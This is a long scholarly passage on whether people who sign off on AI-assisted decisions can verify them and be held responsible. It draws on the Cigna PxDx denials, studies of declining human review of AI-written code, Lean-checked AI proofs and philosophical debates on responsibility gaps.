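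None of this rests on data. The paper's examples are schematic, and Romanchuk and Bondar say that the argument requires only that τ exist, not that it have a particular value. This shows that review must fail at some pace, but not that any given office has reached that pace. They also describe "meaningful verification" as a normative notion and have not tried to measure it, so H is as uncertain as τ. The argument also doesn't establish that review fails suddenly. The time per decision shrinks smoothly as G grows, and a reviewer with half the time she needs may still catch the obvious errors. Experiments would be needed to find out whether her performance collapses at some point or declines gradually.

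### What the officer could do in a day

The benefits officer's H is easier to estimate, at least if 12 minutes is the right time for a file. In that case, her H is 40 files a day and G is 400, ten times H.

| Decisions a day (G) | Time for each | G divided by H |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 200 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 5 |
| 400 | 72 seconds | 10 |

If τ were 5, ritual review would begin above 200 decisions a day, and she would be far past that point. If τ were 12, it would begin only above 480, and her 72 seconds would still be of some use. The agency could find out by planting refusals it knows to be wrong, varying the pace and counting how many she catches. Without such a test, both a manager who thinks 72 seconds is enough and an officer who thinks it is hopeless are guessing.

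She also need not give every file the average 72 seconds. If she signs 363 of them unread, at five seconds each, she has time to read the other 37 properly. By the model's definition there would be no vacuum for those 37, because she had both authority and capacity. If she divided her time evenly, there might be a vacuum for all 400.

This exposes an ambiguity in "capacity". Each of the 363 claimants could correctly say that the signer could have read their file, but she could not have read them all. The model's "available decision window" could mean either the average time she had per case or the longest time she could have spared for one. A tribunal that looks at a single refusal will tend to notice the longest time, and will judge her more harshly than one that looks at her whole day. A tribunal should ask how she spent the whole day and how she chose which files to read.

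The same arithmetic can be used to size a remedy. With ten officers, G would equal H for each. A tool that halved the reading time without loss would double H to 80, but G would still be five times H, so the agency would need five officers. Neither remedy would help an officer who cannot recognise an error in the file, because her H is zero however slowly the files arrive. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that expertise affects capacity and τ, but they analyse limits of time, attention and access, so their model is a better guide to overloaded signers than to unqualified ones.

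### Cigna's doctors

In March 2023 ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum on how doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay for tests and treatments. Software called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis", checked the procedure on each bill against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch with many others. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

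The doctors seem to have lacked information rather than time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken about 40 hours, or one working week out of more than eight. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and that the claims lacked even basic information about the patient. Twelve minutes with the same screen would have helped very little. The doctors were presumably competent to judge many of these claims, but the process didn't give them the information they needed. If it had, they would then have been short of time. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team that built the system, said that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

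The case that opened the investigation shows that access to records is not always enough either. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test on Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find one. An outside doctor read van Terheyden's medical record and decided that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

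Cigna (2023) called the coverage a misrepresentation of a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer public reply, Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and applies to about 50 low-cost procedures that patients have already received. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. These points concern how often PxDx leads to a denial and how much harm a wrong denial does. Cigna also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, which is its only point about whether the signer could judge the claim. Muney had told ProPublica the opposite, that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. If the matching is so simple that it needs no medical judgement, a doctor's signature adds only the impression that a doctor exercised some.

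Members of Cigna-administered health plans sued in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) accepted Cigna's unrebutted evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three could not sue over its use. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge let other plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to a summary on Mondaq, the judge's reasoning on fiduciary duty was that the plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. At that stage a court generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so letting those claims proceed did not settle how the doctors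 worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna would oppose the request in January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply in March. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the parties have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases. That questioning may produce sworn testimony from signers about what they could see when they clicked, which the published documents lack.

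### Code that fewer people read

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of who approved what. A developer who wants to change a program submits the proposed change as a pull request, which a colleague normally examines before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. They didn't reach the target until the tenth month, April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

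The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues count a review as substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment, and the share of pull requests with a substantive human review fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, where the reviewer writes nothing, stayed at about half.

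The figures for individual reviewers come closest to a test of Romanchuk and Bondar's model. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, as one would expect if H is more or less fixed and people just click to approve everything above it. But a silent approval is weak evidence of ritual review, since a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. The company's figures also show that review became thinner, but they don't show that it stopped working as a basis for decisions. A doubled load may be too small to reach the threshold.

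The same data are less helpful on whether automated checks make people read less. Automated review spread as substantive human review declined, which fits the claim. But reviewers' workload was also rising, and either could explain the decline. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were about as likely as others to get a human review after the mandate, and received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers apparently did not approve changes without scrutiny just because AI had written them. To isolate the effect of the checks, researchers would have to add them for some reviewers and not for others while keeping the number of pull requests constant.

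He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, which a manager might cite to argue that none of this matters. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, but merge rate is a poor measure of quality when the approval process has itself become more lenient or automatic. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because defective code that gets through should eventually force somebody to undo it. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. A revert also depends on somebody noticing a problem, which may take longer when fewer people have read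 the code.

Even perfect code would not show that the approvers had reviewed it. Someone who approves a hundred sound changes without reading them has an error-free record, but could not have caught a faulty change. A company can use merge and revert rates to learn something about its software, but a forum that calls an approver to account needs to know whether that approver could have caught an error.

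One company with unlimited AI budgets and a public target is not typical, and wider samples show more mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Among pull requests that showed no sign of AI, about 80% were reviewed by someone other than the author, and this rate barely changed over the period. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people produced it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

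Studies of open-source projects differ on how often code goes unreviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests made by a person together with an AI without any explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing unreviewed, whether people or AI agents had written it. The results may differ partly because the second study calculated a rate for each project before combining them, which prevented a few huge projects from dominating the result. When projects did merge agents' work unreviewed, they were selective. They skipped review for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes, while the rates for human work varied only between 8% and 14%. These projects seem to choose deliberately what to review, as the benefits officer does when she picks 37 files to read. That is easier to defend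 than giving everything a little attention, provided that somebody can explain how they judged the risk.

### Proofs that the signer cannot follow

More time or better access would have helped many of these signers, but neither is enough when the signer cannot follow the work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they range from number theory to statistical physics. An official at a research funder who had to certify one of these results could have the full text and a year free to study it, and still be unable to tell whether the proof was valid.

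Even specialists may need months or years to review a major mathematical result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The article also reports that the independent panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

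Many of the results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. A person or an AI system writes the theorem as a formal statement with exact definitions, then writes the proof as a series of formal steps. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The official can run the check without understanding the steps. If Lean accepts the proof and it contains no unproved placeholders or extra assumptions, she can truthfully vouch that the formal statement follows from Lean's usual axioms.

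But she does not yet know whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If whoever wrote the formal version left out the word "two", the statement would be trivial to prove, because every even number above 2 is a sum of 2s (6 is 2 + 2 + 2). Lean would accept a very short, correct proof, but it could not detect the mistake in the translation.

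Reading the formal statements takes much less work than reading the proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a smaller collection that the company released in August 2026. Checking the translation there means reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. Whether the official can do this depends on the theorem. Anyone who remembers what a prime is could spot the missing "two". But one of the October results concerns the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, and an official who doesn't know what those are cannot tell whether a formal definition describes them correctly. She would need a mathematician to vouch for the statement, though not necessarily one who could follow the proof. The August repository lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", which would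 not help her much, because she would again be relying on a machine for the part that Lean cannot check.

Lean also does not show whether a result is new or important. According to Techno-Science, about 42% of the main results in the October release have a Lean version. For the rest, the official can vouch only that OpenAI published a manuscript.

The example counts against Romanchuk and Bondar's general claim that extra checks make review shallower. They treat a glance at a green tick as no verification, which is fair when the tick means only that some tests passed and nobody knows what the tests left out. A proof checker covers every step of the argument and leaves only a short, definite part for a person to read, so it raises H for anyone who can read that part. Before adding a check to a sign-off, a designer should ask what the signer would still have to examine if the check passed, and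 whether she could do so in the time she has.

In the benefits office, software could in principle confirm that a refusal follows from the recorded facts and the coded rules. The officer would still have to compare the recorded facts with the claimant's documents, and somebody who knows the law would have to check the coded rules once for all claims. Comparing the facts might take the officer three minutes instead of 12, so she could review 160 files a day. If an employer's record showed income that the claimant never had, the software's check would still pass, and only a person who had opened the documents could find the error.

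## Deciding whether lack of control and understanding removes responsibility

The benefits officer had 72 seconds for each file, so she could not have found the mistake in the employer's record that made a valid claim look invalid. It seems unfair to blame her for the refusal. But the two AI systems cannot be blamed either, and if everyone else involved has a good excuse, nobody is responsible for a decision that took away someone's income. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether this can happen.

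### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its best-known form. He was writing about machines that go on changing the rules they act on while they are in use. His reasoning has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does, as long as it works as the manufacturer specified. If it doesn't, we hold the manufacturer responsible.
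3. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
4. So neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
5. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that case.

Society must then give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody is responsible.

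One of his examples is an office tower's lift system, which learns from the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the average wait will eventually reach some minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even if every engineer did the job properly.

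The argument is stronger for a single error than for the decision to run the machine at all. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because a good average guarantees nothing about the next case. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A haulier who sends out 50 lorries with worn brakes cannot predict which one will crash, but is still responsible when one does. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. The benefits agency could likewise have predicted that officers with 72 seconds per file would sign some wrong refusals, even though it could not have predicted this one.

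Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills people it should not have killed, one might blame its programmers, the officer who ordered its use, or the weapon itself. Sparrow argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the programmers or the officer for its choice of target, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that armies should not use these weapons, whereas Matthias thought we could not do without learning machines.

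### What a signature is supposed to add

A human signature is meant to help at step 4, where nobody can predict what the machine will do. Unpredictability matters when the machine acts before anyone can stop it. But the officer sees the software's proposal on her screen before it takes effect, so she only has to judge it, which can be much easier than predicting it. A proof checker, for instance, can verify a proof that no mathematician predicted.

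So the signature answers Matthias's argument if the signer can judge the proposal. If she can't, the organisation has only added another person who doesn't meet the condition in step 1.

Matthias considers this remedy in a footnote on software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. The trivial solution, he says, is to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and a hospital with an expert for every machine would not need the machines. Unlike his expert, a person who signs off may assume responsibility without verifying the decision, which is roughly what Romanchuk and Bondar mean by a responsibility vacuum.

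Matthias also says that experts sometimes cannot supervise a machine because it has more information than they do or works too fast, and sometimes only because supervision would cost too much. The officer's problem is mainly cost, since ten officers could read all 400 files. The agency chose not to employ them, and whoever made that choice controlled whether anyone would read the claim. Matthias's reasoning may well excuse an overloaded signer, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible. That reasoning is stronger where no number of staff could review the work.

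### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They also deny that learning machines created that gap, because large bureaucracies were already causing harms that were hard to blame on anyone.

In a culpability gap, people cause an avoidable harm, but each has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine an automated car in a crash that its driver, manufacturer, software suppliers and regulators could not individually have predicted. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. In an active responsibility gap, which concerns the future,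 the people who design or use a system either don't see that they have a duty to prevent harm or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

| Gap | What is missing | What the officer's signature does |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who did wrong and has no excuse | Appears to close it by supplying a name |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | Leaves it open |
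| Public accountability | An explanation from the public body | Closes part of it, if a forum can call her |
| Active responsibility | People who see and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Leaves it open, and may widen it |

A signature doesn't fully close any of the four responsibility gaps, but it helps most with public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Zouridis and colleagues' finding that discretion in public agencies has moved from the officials who deal with citizens to the IT experts and data analysts who turn the law into software. Many of these experts work for private companies that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. The signature at least gives a claimant the name of an officer to ask, and a tribunal can call her. But other people made most of the choices that decided the claim, and their names don't appear on the decision.

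A signature is most misleading when there is a culpability gap. Signing gives the officer no new knowledge, so if she had a good excuse before she signed, she still has it afterwards. But her signature does give people someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that culpability gaps can feed people's desire for a scapegoat.

The moral accountability gap remains because the officer cannot tell the claimant why the software proposed a refusal. Requiring her signature could strengthen or weaken active responsibility. It may remind her of her duty to the claimant, although it gives her no training and no power to resist her manager. But the engineers may take less care because they know that someone will approve each decision after them.

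Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to treating all four as parts of one problem. He defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories allow us to assign. Progress on the other problems may not reduce this mismatch. If the law required agencies to use explainable AI, for example, the public might get much better explanations and still have nobody to blame. His objection is a good reason for an agency to say which gap it wants a signature to close, since evidence that a signature narrows one gap is little evidence that it narrows the others.

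### Being able to refuse

Part of the appeal of a signature is that the signer could have refused. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, turn this idea into a formal definition. In their model, several agents, human or artificial, each act once in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. A formula γ (gamma) states a rule that the outcome must satisfy, such as "no good claim is refused". With the earlier agents' choices held fixed, agent *i* is responsible under this condition:

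Responsible(i) ⇔ ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here vᵢ is agent *i*'s choice, and *n* is the number of agents. Agent *i* is responsible if the actual outcome broke the rule and *i* could have made a choice that would have kept the rule no matter what the later agents did.

Jiang and Naumov give an example in which two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, and warn that each factory may blame the other. The benefits office has the same structure, because a wrong refusal takes effect only if the software proposes it and the officer signs it. By the definition, both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

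Nobody acts after the last signer, so her condition is shorter:

Responsible(n) ⇔ ¬γ ∧ ∃vₙ γ

If a person is responsible for a harm whenever she had an option that would have prevented it, then a signer whose refusal always prevents the harm is responsible for every harm that occurs. An organisation can therefore eliminate all its responsibility gaps, in this sense, by putting one person with a veto at the end of the process, no matter how many AI systems come before her or how little she can see. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking an arbitrary mechanism for gaps is computationally very hard, but it is immediately clear that a mechanism with such a signer has none.

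The result depends on whether her refusal would have prevented the harm. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board votes no first, the governor can do nothing, so by the definition he is not responsible for the execution. The board isn't responsible either, because the governor might have said no anyway. The officer would be in the governor's position if every file she held went through automatically a week later.

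The definition also goes beyond what its philosophical source supports. Jiang and Naumov take it from a principle stated by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if the person "could have done otherwise". This principle makes an alternative necessary for responsibility, but their definition treats it as sufficient. Frankfurt also stated the principle in order to argue that it was false.

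### Adding what the signer could know

The officer knows that the software has proposed a refusal, but not whether the claim is good. We can add this to the definition. Let K be the set of possible files that she could not have told apart from the actual one, given her time and information. She is then responsible only if a single choice would have kept the rule for every file in K:

Responsible(signer) ⇔ ¬γ ∧ ∃a ∀w ∈ K γ(w, a)

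Here *a* is her choice and *w* is a possible file. Perhaps surprisingly, the new condition makes no difference if the only rule is that no good claim is refused. She could keep that rule by holding every file, and she wouldn't need to know anything to do it. The result changes once the rule also says that correct decisions must go through on time:

| | She signs the refusal | She holds it |
|---|---|---|
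| The claim is good | Breaks the rule: wrong refusal | Keeps the rule |
| The claim is bad | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule: needless delay |

An officer who can read the file knows which situation she is in, so she is responsible if she chooses wrongly. If she sees only a score, she can't tell which situation she is in, and no choice is right in both. She is therefore not responsible for the wrong refusal, even though she could have stopped it.

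Whether ignorance excuses a signer depends partly on whether she could safely decline to sign. A research funder's official who cannot follow a proof can decline to certify it, usually with little harm to anyone. She doesn't need to understand the proof to know she shouldn't vouch for it, so her ignorance is a poor excuse. The benefits officer has a better excuse, because holding files delays decisions for people who need the money.

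Somebody has to decide whether a delay counts as a failure, and the signer should know the answer in advance. Otherwise her managers can find her at fault whatever she does.

The knowledge condition is too lenient in one respect. It requires a choice that would have worked for every file the officer couldn't rule out, so an officer who was 95% sure that a refusal was wrong and signed it anyway would escape responsibility. A better version would require only that one choice was clearly better given what she could have known.

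### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026, a more ambitious result appeared that takes into account what each agent could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that when AI agents are autonomous enough, there is sometimes no legitimate way to divide up responsibility for what they and people do together. By accountability they mean shares of responsibility for an outcome, which can go to people or to machines. Nobody in their model has to explain anything to a forum. They lay down four axioms for the shares:

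- Attributability: an agent has a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome.
- Foreseeability: an agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given its action and what it knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem also assumes that the people and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each influences the next and the last influences the first. Each AI agent must act partly as its human supervisor would wish and partly on its own conclusions. The loop must settle into a single stable state, and an agent must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some effect on that outcome.

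Tibebu and Shemtaga then measure how often an AI agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of hers. They multiply the two to get its compound autonomy. Let Λ (lambda) be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. They argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can have foreseen the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has C members, their shares can add up to at most C(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 when:

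Λ > 1 − 1/C

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 0.9, and no member can bear the remaining 0.1.

The benefits office falls outside the theorem because it has no loop. The first AI system sends a proposal to the second, the second sends a score to the officer, and nothing goes back. Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss a very similar case, in which public officials review everything that AI systems produce before acting on it. They conclude that responsibility can be fully assigned there, however autonomous the systems are. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a signer at the end of a chain is in an impossible position. But their conclusion is of little help to the claimant, because much of the responsibility could be assigned to software that no tribunal can question.

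It also seems to conflict with Tibebu and Shemtaga's own foreseeability axiom. Suppose that 2% of the proposed refusals are wrong, and that neither the officer nor the two AI systems have any information about which ones. Each could foresee a wrong refusal with probability 0.02, so together they can bear at most 6% of the responsibility for it. The other 94% is left unassigned, even though there is no loop. The agency would need 50 contributors with the same foresight to account for all of it. For systems below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga use a legal test of causation to argue that the probabilities add up to at least 1, but a test of causation can't guarantee that.

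The axiom is implausible in ordinary cases too. Under it, a driver who knowingly takes a 5% risk of killing a pedestrian, and does kill one, would bear at most a twentieth of the responsibility. One step in the proof of the theorem also looks doubtful. It concludes that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome well because nobody in the loop knows much about an AI agent's beliefs. But if something happens 95% of the time, people can foresee it without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs.

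Some sign-offs do contain loops. If the officer could return a file with a comment, and the first system then revised its proposal and the second scored it again, the three would form a loop with a threshold of 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest using past approvals and rejections to estimate how often an AI agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. If the officer had approved 396 of 400 proposals without reading them, the estimate would be 1%, so Λ could be no higher than 0.01. By this measure, the arrangement looks safest when the signer approves everything. Their experiments on 3,000 randomly generated systems don't resolve this problem because, as they acknowledge, the experiments test only the model's internal consistency.

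### Doubts about the gap

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can still have enough control over whether it does harm to be responsible for that harm. He also sets a strict test for a responsibility gap. As Da Silva summarises it, a "merely minimal agent" must have done something for which nobody is responsible, but for which a human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

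The wrong refusal meets the last requirement, since an official who had refused the claim after reading it carelessly would be responsible. It meets the first if the software counts as a minimal agent. The remaining question is whether somebody is responsible in the way that a commander is. The best reply to Himmelreich is that many cases have no such person. Da Silva mentions self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted. But in the benefits office, whoever installed the software and set the pace has that role. Himmelreich's argument is convincing there, and it makes that person responsible rather than the officer.

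Daniel Tigard (2021) thinks that people see gaps partly because they look only for someone to blame. On Da Silva's reading, Tigard argues that other practices, such as asking people for their reasons, can address some apparent gaps. Maximilian Kiener even holds that AI leaves responsibility abundant. Da Silva replies to such arguments that one form of responsibility can't always replace another. For example, a clear explanation of the refusal won't cover the rent the claimant missed, and it may not identify anyone who wronged her.

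Other sceptics accept that gaps occur but doubt that they matter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Nobody is culpable, and we accept this if the builders made the risk as low as was technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we already know what reasonable care is. We do for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about it for AI. An agency using this argument would have to say how many wrong refusals it tolerates and show that fewer were not feasible, which would be difficult when each file gets 72 seconds.

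Peter Königs (2022) responds to Danaher's worry that people will lose trust in the law if it gives them nobody to punish. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports his argument that a legal sanction can be justified by its future effects, and that such a sanction can satisfy the public's desire for justice. This is difficult to apply to signers, because a penalty has good effects only if it falls on someone who can change what happens next. Fining the officer doesn't give her successor more time. Königs's view also weakens the case for some sign-offs, because if responsibility gaps are mostly harmless, an agency has less reason to add a person just to fill one.

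### Whether knowledge and control are the right place to look

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think the debate has concentrated on the wrong conditions. Research in cognitive science suggests that people often don't know why they act as they do and have less control over their behaviour than they suppose, yet we still hold one another responsible. If limited understanding and control don't rule out responsibility among people, they can't be what makes AI special.

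Vallor and Vierkant prefer accounts on which the point of holding people responsible is to make them better agents. As Gogoshin describes it, other people's resentment or gratitude is supposed to teach us which moral reasons we overlooked and gradually make us more sensitive to them. Vallor and Vierkant argue that the real gap is one of vulnerability, because what an AI system does can hurt people, but the system isn't vulnerable to their anger.

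A signature doesn't fill this gap, even though the officer does have something to fear. Blame improves her only if she can act on the lesson, and she can't learn to read a file in 72 seconds when it takes 12 minutes. Her ignorance also differs from the kind that cognitive scientists study. Someone who doesn't know her own motives usually still knows what she is doing, whereas the officer doesn't know whether she is refusing a good claim. She would know if she had more time and the right documents. So knowledge and control do distinguish a signer who can review a decision from one who can't, even if they don't distinguish people from machines.

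Gogoshin is even more sceptical. She grants that AI produces responsibility gaps, but argues that they are neither new nor worse than what we had before, because our practices of blame were already flawed and often harmful. She thinks we should care about how people make moral decisions, and which human actors and agendas are behind an AI system. If she is right, an agency should worry less about whom to blame for the refusal and more about why it chose 400 files a day. But as long as agencies discipline people, it matters whether the person they discipline had an excuse.

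Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap created by AI is one of two older problems. If we are looking for responsible individuals, it is the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. If we stop looking for individuals, we have to accept that a group, such as the agency itself, can be responsible.

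Da Silva gives a reason to doubt that gaps and many hands always coincide. He describes a committee of three that will cut its colleagues' pay to fund safety measures only if a majority agrees on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue and so opposes the cut, yet every issue gets two votes out of three and the cut goes through. Only three people are involved and everyone knows what each of them did, but the employees may still find no individual whom they can fairly blame. Llorca Albareda could answer that the committee itself is responsible, which is the other half of the proposal.

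Investigators could test whether the responsibility gap in the benefits office is only a problem of many hands by tracing everyone's contribution. If it were, they would find enough individual fault to account for the wrong refusal. But they might find that the employer made an honest typing error, that the supplier had tested its software properly, and that the agency had allowed 12 minutes to review a file in which nobody could have spotted the mistake. The refusal would then look more like an accident than a responsibility gap, and paying the claimant would matter more to her than finding someone to blame. Since the office actually allows only 72 seconds a file, investigators would probably find somebody at fault before they reached the officer.

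## Working out what a signer who could not review can still answer for

Even if investigators trace the fault to the manager or the supplier, the claimant may write to the officer, whose name is on the refusal. The claimant could ask "Why was I refused?" or "Why did you sign without checking?" The officer never opened the file, so she had no reasons of her own for the refusal, but she decided to sign without opening it and can give her reasons for that.

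She could honestly answer the first question by saying, "The software proposed a refusal and I approved it. I don't know why it proposed one, but I can pass your question to someone who can find out." If she then opens the file and finds income in an employer's record, she can tell the claimant about it, but so could any colleague. She didn't know about the income when she signed, so it wasn't her reason for signing. If she writes "I refused your claim because of your income", the claimant will wrongly think that a person read the record and believed it before refusing the claim.

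The officer can say much more in reply to the second: "I had 400 decisions to sign that day, which is 72 seconds each. I read the 37 files with the most money at stake. I signed the rest, including yours, because the second system had scored them as safe and holding them would have left hundreds of people without money for the weekend. I told my manager in March that I couldn't read them all, and nothing changed. I was wrong to let yours through, and I'm sorry." The claimant can argue with all of this, for example by asking why the sum at stake should decide whose file gets read, or why the officer complained only once. By Smith's standard it is an answer, because the officer has given reasons meant to justify what she did.

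Other signers would need different answers. A Cigna doctor who saw no patient records couldn't blame a shortage of time, and would have to explain why he denied payment based on two codes. A research funder's official who couldn't follow a proof would have to explain why she certified it when she could have declined. The officer must also answer for signing a false statement if the form reads "I have considered this claim", but not if it reads "I release this decision".

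### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person can owe an answer for a harm she caused through no fault of her own. The officer might therefore still owe an answer even if she persuaded everyone that she did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and credits Duff with the idea that answerability can be strict.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child. Williams was interested in the driver's sorrow, which is mixed with the wish that his own actions had played no part. Kiener thinks that the child's parents have a right to ask the driver to account for the accident, and that he must reply, even though he wasn't negligent and couldn't have foreseen it.

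Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against collisions. The lorry driver fulfilled his obligation but still caused a collision, so he is answerable for it. This differs from strict liability because evidence of due care can clear him of blame, though he must still answer for the collision.

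Kiener's argument for this builds on John Gardner, whose account of justification and excuse the officer could use in her defence. Gardner holds that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. If a parent had good reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't, the parent now has reason to take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise.

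Kiener then asks what the next best thing is for the driver, who has hit a child despite having every reason not to. He must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would disrespect the child and the parents and harm them further. He avoids this by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and telling the parents what care he took. Answering them is therefore at least part of the next best thing.

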